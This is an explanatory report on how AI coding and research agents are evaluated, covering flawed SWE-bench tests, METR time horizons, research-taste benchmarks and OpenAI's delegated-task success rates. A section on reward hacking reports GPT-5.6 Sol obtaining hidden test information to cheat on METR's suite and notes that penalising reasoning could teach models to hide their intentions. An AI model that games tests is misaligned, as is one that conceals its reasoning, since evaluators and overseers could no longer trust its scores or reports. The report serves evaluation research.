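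With a flatter slope of 0.3, the same change in scoring would give a horizon of 9.5 minutes, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the slope. The slope is hard to estimate from SWE-bench Verified because its problems cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. The working times are also coarse because the benchmark gives only bands, such as 15 minutes to 1 hour, and METR replaced each band with its geometric mean, in this case 30 minutes.

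METR considers it well established that the tests overstate the horizon by a large factor, but it draws no conclusion about the trend. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer under the tests.

Dividing METR's published time horizons by seven would be a mistake, because they come from different tasks. In the RE-Bench environment where an agent speeds up a training script, for example, readable code is not part of the goal, so a reviewer would have fewer reasons to overrule the scorer. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of issues that averaged 1.3 hours, which fits its horizon of about an hour on METR's own suite. When METR looked only at whether the code worked, the real issues were no harder than its benchmark tasks, but a difference appeared when people also judged the rest of the work.

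### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems from an earlier version of the benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

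The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.
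- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would already be close to that maximum.

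However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a specific parameter name, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the name from a later version of the software. When OpenAI then prompted Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a version of GPT-5.2 about the benchmark, all three reproduced parts of some solutions or problem descriptions from memory. Strict tests had lowered the scores and training on public code had raised them, so readers could not tell how much of a new model's gain came from better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

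METR's maintainers had found less evidence that tests were too strict. They reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. This is compatible with OpenAI's result. METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI counted faulty problems, while METR counted problems where a valid solution had failed. METR's count would be lower because many solutions that fail a faulty test would have been wrong anyway.

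OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

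Some of these tests were lax enough to pass incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. The scores also suggest that some faults raised results while others lowered them. If 30% of the tasks were broken and every one of them rejected correct work, no agent could have scored above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements or memory. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the scores, because the faults may help one model and hurt another.

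### Scores gained by exploiting the scorer

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The score from such a run provides very little evidence of whether the agent could do the work, unlike the score from an honest but incomplete solution that passes a lax test.

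When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat.

METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules.

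| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest value for GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, although both come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

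If six runs on a long task included one honest success, two honest failures and three cases of cheating, the success rate would be 17% (1/6) with cheating counted as failure, 33% (1/3) if METR discarded the cheating runs, and 67% (4/6) with cheating counted as success. The suite has few very long tasks, so changes like this on a handful of them can move the whole curve.

All three rules depend on a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes it could not have solved the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them assumes the cheating runs would otherwise have gone like the rest, but a model may cheat mainly on tasks it cannot solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The missing data helps explain the upper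 limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It based its risk assessment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company's legal and communications staff to approve the report. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

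### What better scoring costs

An evaluator can keep automatic tests and have experts review a random sample of the results. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks, and reviewers accept 25 of 50 passing solutions. The corrected score is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 38%. If the reviewers also accept 5 of 50 failed solutions, the score rises by 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 percentage points. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews. The reviewers also need a control, such as METR's human solutions, to show how strict they are.

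Such reviews take a lot of expert labour. OpenAI's first audit required at least 828 assessments (138 problems with six engineers each), and the second required 1,430. Those assessments only checked the benchmarks, but correcting scores by hand requires reviewing each new model's work. OpenAI considers expert grading increasingly necessary despite the expense, and points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. A judge model would cost less but would add errors, as one did on PaperBench.

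Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code that only satisfies the tests. But an agent cannot check what a hidden test requires, so its instructions have to be especially complete. SWE-bench Verified's instructions were incomplete. Hiding the tests during the run is also not enough if the original solution is public, because a model may have learned it in training. Private tasks reduce that risk, but somebody has to write them, and outsiders cannot check them for faults. To run open models on its private tasks, METR also has to find hosting companies that retain no data. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden test suite, so the test environment has to be secure too.

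Reading the agents' transcripts can reveal cheating that a final score does not show. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation takes much longer, partly because suspicious runs have to be checked. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. This kind of review requires the developer to give evaluators access to the model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer also has to avoid penalising the model for what appears in that reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. Cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success, even under METR's strictest rule.

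Reporting results under several scoring rules takes almost no extra computing power, because the evaluator can rescore the same runs. Someone still has to decide which runs involved cheating, and the result is no longer a single number. If a company had set a safety threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. An evaluator can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient result by choosing the main rule before the test and publishing the results under all of the rules.

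## Research taste and judgement without an automatic checker

Experts can correct an automatic score for code because they can read the code, run it and compare it with a project's standards. They have much less evidence when judging a proposed experiment that nobody has run. Choosing well among such proposals is part of research taste, the skill of deciding which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

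Good research taste saves time and computing power. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They needed roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent speed-up, and most of that time went into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If, for example, 12 of the 16 hours went into failures, someone who could recognise half of those failures in advance would need only 10 hours, without writing code any faster.

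Evaluators can measure research taste by asking a model for a prediction that an experiment later tests, or by asking experts to judge a proposal or finished research.

### Predicting which of two ideas worked

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions with known answers. A model or a person reads descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which did better on a set of benchmarks.

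The ideas and results come from papers at leading AI conferences. Wen and colleagues only paired ideas tested in the same paper, because settings may differ between papers. The idea that won on more benchmarks counts as better, so a tiny lead on four benchmarks out of five is enough. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. A language model extracted the examples, and 16 students checked them against the original papers. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth. The final test set has 1,585 pairs.

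The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with an agent that finds and summarises related papers. This system chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 reached about 52%, and o3 and other leading models of the time did about the same or slightly better.

Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes the 52% score hard to compare with chance. Each model saw every pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and got no credit if its two answers conflicted. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, not 50%. If a model answered consistently on 80% of the pairs and scored 52%, it was right on 65% of the pairs it answered consistently. The models may therefore have had more skill than 52% suggests.

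The fine-tuned system also gives no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. A research team could use the version that scored 77% to sort a long list of ideas, but not to learn why an idea should fail or how to improve it.

A pairwise test covers only a small part of taste. One idea wins even if both are poor or the goal is not worth reaching.

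### Keeping the answers away from the model

A model that had read a paper during training could remember which idea won. Wen and colleagues therefore required at least one idea in every test pair to have appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. They also limited the search agent to papers from before that date and instructed the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out all results.

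Always picking the newer idea might also score well without any taste, because authors tend to publish a new method when it beats older ones. To check for this, the researchers compared pairs in which the newer idea won with pairs in which the older one did, and the system was about equally accurate on both. It had a slight bias towards longer descriptions. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same data raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that the data contains no easy shortcut.

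These checks cannot rule out every hint, because researchers writing up a finished paper already know how the experiments turned out when they explain their method. A cleaner test used 35 ideas that researchers had carried out but never published, some of them from an AI system. Accuracy on these was 63.6%, down from 77%. Hints in the published descriptions may explain part of the drop, or the unpublished ideas may have been harder to tell apart.

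*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from public leaderboards and finds that small fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models at predicting which research ideas will do better. The leaderboard records may contain errors, and the paper does not measure how much such a model would help someone choose ideas. Choosing ideas is harder than the test, because an AI system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those a predictor rates highest will tend to select ideas that the predictor overrates. The predictor's accuracy on ordinary ideas from published papers may not carry over to these.

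### How well experts predicted

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. Five experts judged the pairs in each of five topics, for a total of 45 pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%.

The experts got 22 of the 45 pairs right and the system got 29, which is weak evidence that the system is better. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the system's lead runs from about −5 to +36 percentage points. The system's 77% accuracy on the full test set is far more certain, but no human attempted that set.

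The experts' agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the 75.8% agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But an expert's own vote helps to form the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time:

(2 × (1 × 5 + 5 × 4 + 10 × 3) / 32) / 5 = 0.69

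The experts therefore agreed only slightly more than chance would produce.

The paper also reports a higher human accuracy of 60.0%, which counts only the most accurate expert on each topic. Selecting experts by their results on the same pairs used to score them inflates this figure. If five people guessed independently at random on nine pairs per topic, the best guesser would average about 69%. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that even the best experts could predict the outcomes.

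The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, whereas in their own work they could read further, ask colleagues or run a small trial before committing to an idea. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset and found that mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled the experts. The result therefore casts more doubt on quick judgements from written descriptions than on how experienced researchers choose projects.

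### Citations as a measure of taste

Benchmark results exist only for ideas that aim at a benchmark. TastyBench, an early-stage project, instead uses how fast a paper gathers citations. Its designers collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. For each paper they fitted a straight line to its citations over the first 15 months:

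citations(t) = a + bt

The slope b is the paper's citation velocity. The model under test reads a short statement of each paper's core idea and repeatedly chooses between two papers. An Elo system, the rating method used in chess, converts these choices into a ranking. The model's score is the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally poorly, whichever of three prompts the designers used. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 papers, helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. The designers concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste, but since no people had taken the test, they did not claim that the models were worse than people.

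With 38 papers, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.32 to be clearly different from zero, so TastyBench could miss a modest ability to pick influential papers. It also includes only papers that had already gathered 20 citations, which excludes the failures that a researcher with good taste would most want to avoid.

Citations probably reflect taste to some extent, since other researchers tend to cite methods they use. They also reflect the authors' reputation, the popularity of the topic and whether usable code came with the paper. A careful result that saves other laboratories from a dead end may get few citations. Citation counts also leave out how much computing power an idea takes to test, although taste is valuable in AI R&D largely because it gets more out of limited computing power. If one idea gets twice the citations of another but needs 50 times the computing power to test, a laboratory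 might be right to choose the less-cited idea.

Following Cronbach and Meehl, a defender of citation velocity as a measure of taste would have to show that it correlates more strongly with other signs of taste, such as later experimental success, than with fame. TastyBench does not include this comparison. A model could score low because it lacks taste or because citations depend on things missing from the description, and it could score high because it recognizes what is fashionable.

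Evaluators could instead ask a model how it would approach a problem that researchers solved only after the model's training ended, and have a judge compare its proposal with the method that worked. This would test whether the model can come up with ideas, not just choose between them, but it would penalise a good proposal that nobody had tried.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

Evaluators can ask experts how good an idea seems instead of waiting for an outcome. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 NLP researchers to write new ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas but more novel, and the difference in novelty was statistically significant.

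The AI system was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The system's ideas that reached reviewers were therefore those that a ranking model had placed highest based only on their written descriptions.

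The scores of ideas selected this way can overstate their quality. If half of the variation in ratings reflects real quality and half is error, an idea that scores two points above average can be expected to be only one point better than average. The more ideas the system chooses from, the more likely it is that error raised the winner's score. Human reviewers would correct this if their errors were unrelated to the ranking model's, but both may rate confident, detailed descriptions too highly.

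### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

The same group tested the ratings by having other researchers carry out the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to 19 human and 24 AI ideas on topics the researchers had chosen. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each, then submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 reviews of the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

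The table gives the average scores, out of 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On effectiveness, the AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas to 0.66 points behind. On all four criteria, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The difference was 1.0 to 1.8 points, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025 after correction for multiple tests.

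The claim that human ideas were better in the end has weaker support. If each of the 181 reviews is treated as a separate observation, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The difference in excitement is about 0.6 points, or a third of a standard deviation. But reviews of the same project are not independent, because they respond to the same strengths and faults. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the differences after execution is significant. The study shows that the AI ideas lost the lead they had before execution, but not that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

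Si and colleagues looked for other explanations. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost identically for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and for code quality (3.58 out of 5 for both), so careless work on the AI ideas is an unlikely cause. Researchers given human ideas worked longer, averaging 113 hours against 94, which could have improved their papers somewhat. Only one researcher carried out each idea, so each project's score reflects both the idea's quality and that researcher's skill, and random assignment evens out differences in skill only on average.

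Before execution, reviewers had to guess whether a method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, as well as missing comparisons and weak experiments that a proposal does not reveal. The first rating therefore measured how promising experts found a description, which is a poor proxy for whether the work would succeed. For AI ideas, the first ratings were mostly too high.

Si and colleagues found that ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. The average ratings for human ideas stayed stable, but this does not show that the first ratings were accurate, because rises and falls in individual ratings can cancel out. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that had seemed more exciting before execution tended to have less exciting results.

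Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the drop may be a different size for its successors. But the measurement problem does not depend on the model. If the evaluation had ended with ratings of proposals, this AI system would have appeared to have better ideas than experts.

Replacing the experts with a model would make ratings cheaper but would not supply the missing results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that model judges vary greatly between tasks and that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

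### Agents on unpublished research questions

Experts who judge finished research can look at its results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses a method it calls shadow evaluation, in which researchers review an agent's attempt at the question behind their own unpublished paper as they would review a conference submission. They have spent months on the question, so they can tell whether the agent made progress. Because their paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up their answer.

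The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for calls to the model, additional GPU credit and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers. The overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers were confident or certain of their verdicts. Originality scored best, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The reviewers objected mostly to unprincipled choices of data and experiments, unclear writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

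The agents' logs show poor taste more specifically than the scores do. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They then tested these on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated, and presented the negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They could apparently think of a good direction but misjudged how much evidence they needed to accept or abandon it.

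The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. Recognising a weakness and knowing what to do about it are separate skills, so a test that only asks a model to criticise papers would not measure the second.

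The time limit does not seem to explain the result. The agents had six days, much less than the months the authors had taken, but both stopped with hours remaining and more than half of the money for model calls unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures, so neither the scaffold nor the choice of model is likely to be the whole cause.

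Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. A system that produced an acceptable paper half the time would have a 25% chance of two rejections in a row. The study also lacks a human control like the one METR used with its software maintainers. The authors might also have rejected the work of a capable outside researcher who had spent six days on each question. That comparison would have shown how much of the verdict was due to the authors' standard.

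The authors knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The researchers acknowledge both risks and have released the agent's paper and logs for the question that is now public, so that other specialists can judge them. Blind review would hide who did the work, but its reviewers would know less about the question. It would also make selective reporting easy. If one in ten of a system's papers were good enough to be accepted, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

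When an idea has a measurable effect, an automatic scorer can test whether it works and an expert can judge its other qualities. METR had six models try to improve a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer then reviewed the ideas and estimated that about 70% could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. His opinion was needed only on the ideas' originality and their fit with the rest of the code, because the timing showed whether they worked.

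### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

In one judgement task from METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, so its staff have a practical reason to care whether a design is good.

METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements conflict if the bar means "useful", but both can be true if the bar is lower, for example if it marks a sensible design that still needs too much work to be worth running. The summary does not define the bar or give the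 number of designs, so we can safely conclude only that ratings rose over the year, not that any design was good enough to use.

A verbal grade like this also has no obvious unit of progress. If models go from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year, nobody can tell whether the next grade will take another year or three months. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

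In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result depends on what METR accepts as the right score for an argument. If METR uses experts' scores as the standard, the task measures how well a model reproduces those experts' judgement, and a model that noticed a flaw they had all missed would lose points for it. Still, trial and error, which helps agents on coding tasks, is of little use in judging philosophical arguments, and a model that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one will probably have similar trouble with the reasoning in a research paper.

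The results fit what OpenAI has seen in its own research, where agents still struggle with judgement and experiment planning, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### Whether experts are a sound standard

Experts disagree even about finished work. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run, and half of the variation in scores was subjective, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* recounts. Averaging helps with this kind of disagreement. If half of the variance in one review comes from the reviewer's personal judgement, that share falls to a fifth in the average of four reviews:

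(1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 0.2

Si and colleagues obtained four or five reviews per project, which makes their average scores far steadier than a single opinion.

Adding reviewers does not correct a mistake they share. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a vote among five experts did no better than chance, perhaps because the same features of an idea misled several of them. Reviewers who share a mistake will agree with each other, so the mistake can be found only by comparing their judgements with outcomes.

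Experts who predict results poorly can still judge completed research. Someone who can't guess which of two training methods will work better may still see that a finished experiment used too little data to support its conclusion. The authors who rejected the agents' papers were judging finished work, and they had months of experience with the same question. Their verdicts deserve more weight than a rating of an untested proposal, even though there were only two papers.

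Before relying on a rater's scores for untested ideas, an evaluator would need to show that the rater's past scores predicted later results, which is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, their 43 projects and 181 reviews cost roughly $123,000 before computing costs, or about $2,900 per idea. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between ratings and outcomes requires about 85 completed projects, which would cost some $245,000. The researchers who carried out the ideas earned only $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for work on the NanoGPT speedrun, labour for 85 such projects would cost about $1.3 million. The ideas would still have to be small enough for one person to test in a hundred hours.

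## OpenAI's success rates on delegated research tasks

Paying researchers to carry out projects just to check a rating is expensive, but AI companies already use agents for part of their everyday research. OpenAI uses records of this work to measure the share of delegated tasks that coding agents complete. It published results in two reports, on 6 September and 18 November 2026.

The tasks come from researchers who wanted the results, so nobody had to invent them. The agents also work with OpenAI's own code, tools and data. But OpenAI doesn't control the set of tasks, which changes from month to month, and it has no answer key.

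### From a work session to a success rate

For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels records of other agents' work. The unit is a session in which a member of the research organisation gives an agent something to do. Each session gets an estimate of how long a person would have needed, which places it in a band such as four to eight hours. The classifier then looks for evidence of what happened and labels the outcome as a success, a failure or uncertain. OpenAI leaves out the uncertain cases:

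success rate = successes / (successes + failures)

Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort the success rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 sessions, 300 succeed, 300 fail and 400 are uncertain. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. The tasks with a clear outcome are also unlikely to be typical. A training run that never started leaves obvious evidence, while a poor suggestion for the next experiment may leave none. So although OpenAI starts with real work, its success rate, like a benchmark, covers only the part that can be scored.

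The human times are estimates, apparently also made by the classifier. METR pays people to attempt many of its shorter tasks, but nobody at OpenAI repeats a delegated task by hand to time it. If the classifier tends to overestimate, some three-hour tasks will be placed in the four-to-eight-hour band and raise that band's success rate.

OpenAI's September graph omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users, so that a few people cannot determine a monthly value. A point based on exactly 50 independent sessions would still be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 percentage points at a success rate of 46%.

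### A stricter measure in November

In September, a session could count as a success even if the researcher had stepped in to help. OpenAI reported these interventions separately, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one. The main figures in the November report are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

The two definitions can give very different numbers. If agents succeed on 60 of 100 tasks but need help on 33 of those 60, their success rate is 60% with help allowed and 27% without it. Because the definition changed, the two series can't be treated as one trend. The November report also covers March to October instead of January to July, and adds results for particular kinds of work.

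"Without intervention" is a rough criterion. A researcher may interrupt because the agent has made a mistake, because the original request left out a detail, or because a new result has changed the plan. Only the first reason reflects badly on the agent. A session may also have no interventions because the researcher was not watching closely.

### Results by length and kind of work

Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, according to OpenAI.

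| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates differ much more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
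|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running trained models for users) | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run has a narrow job and can compare what it sees with a known healthy state. Inference code has to work with a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, so it can go wrong in more ways.

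OpenAI also grouped the work into broader phases. TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. This order is surprising because agents do best on benchmarks where they can run code and check the result, and analysis is among the hardest parts of research to score.

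One possible reason is that the analysis tasks were easier ones, such as summarising a set of results. Another is that failures are easier to see in code. A program that crashes has clearly failed, but a researcher may accept a plausible but wrong explanation of a result and discover the error weeks later, if at all. OpenAI's researchers reported that work that seemed complete could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct. The 58% and 43% success rates may therefore reflect different standards of success as well as different levels of skill.

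### The claim to have built a research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, 2026). In the September report, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that could do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

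This definition leaves out research taste, since people choose the task and direct the work. It also doesn't specify a success rate. A system that completes one in ten three-day tasks "can" do such tasks in one sense, but nobody would rely on it for them. METR's time horizon avoids this ambiguity by specifying a success rate along with a task length.

OpenAI supported the claim with several kinds of evidence. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers were running more experiments each, although OpenAI noted that available computing power had grown too. Fewer people were asking for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding support sessions.

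Most of these figures measure how much researchers use agents. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 workdays represent work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night on a failed approach adds to the total, and so do four agents that try the same problem. The drop in support requests is better evidence of usefulness, because people asked colleagues less often for help they still needed. But those requests were for troubleshooting, which is a small part of an intern's job.

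The success rates are the most direct evidence, but they don't show that the system meets the part of the definition about tasks that take days. The longest tasks OpenAI discusses when reporting these rates take four to eight hours, and most successes on them involved human help. The definition allows this help, since it requires only that the system work under human direction. But in the November figures, agents working alone failed on 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The claim is therefore plausible for a closely supervised intern, but much less plausible for one left alone for several days.

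Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's claim to have "reached" the goal, because no outsider agreed in advance on what would count as failure, but it does not make the underlying figures false. OpenAI's motives were also mixed. As it released the report, its chief scientist published a call for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

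### Researchers choose what to delegate

Unlike a benchmark, which gives every model the same tasks, OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate each day. Researchers have good reason to change those choices as they learn what agents can do. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the rise in success rates from March to October, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports.

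Take just two kinds of work, and suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is:

0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%

If monitoring grows to 80% of the delegated tasks, the rate becomes:

0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% = 68%

The overall success rate has risen by 16 percentage points, even though the agents are no better at any type of task. In this example, raising monitoring's share of the tasks from zero to 39% would lift the overall rate from 25% to 46%, which is nearly all of the improvement OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

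The actual mix of work did change. In September, OpenAI sorted the text that its agents produced into six phases of AI R&D, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November results. But the figures measure the amount of text, not the number of tasks, and they don't show how the mix changed within the two-to-four-hour band, so we can't use them to work out how much of the rise came from delegation.

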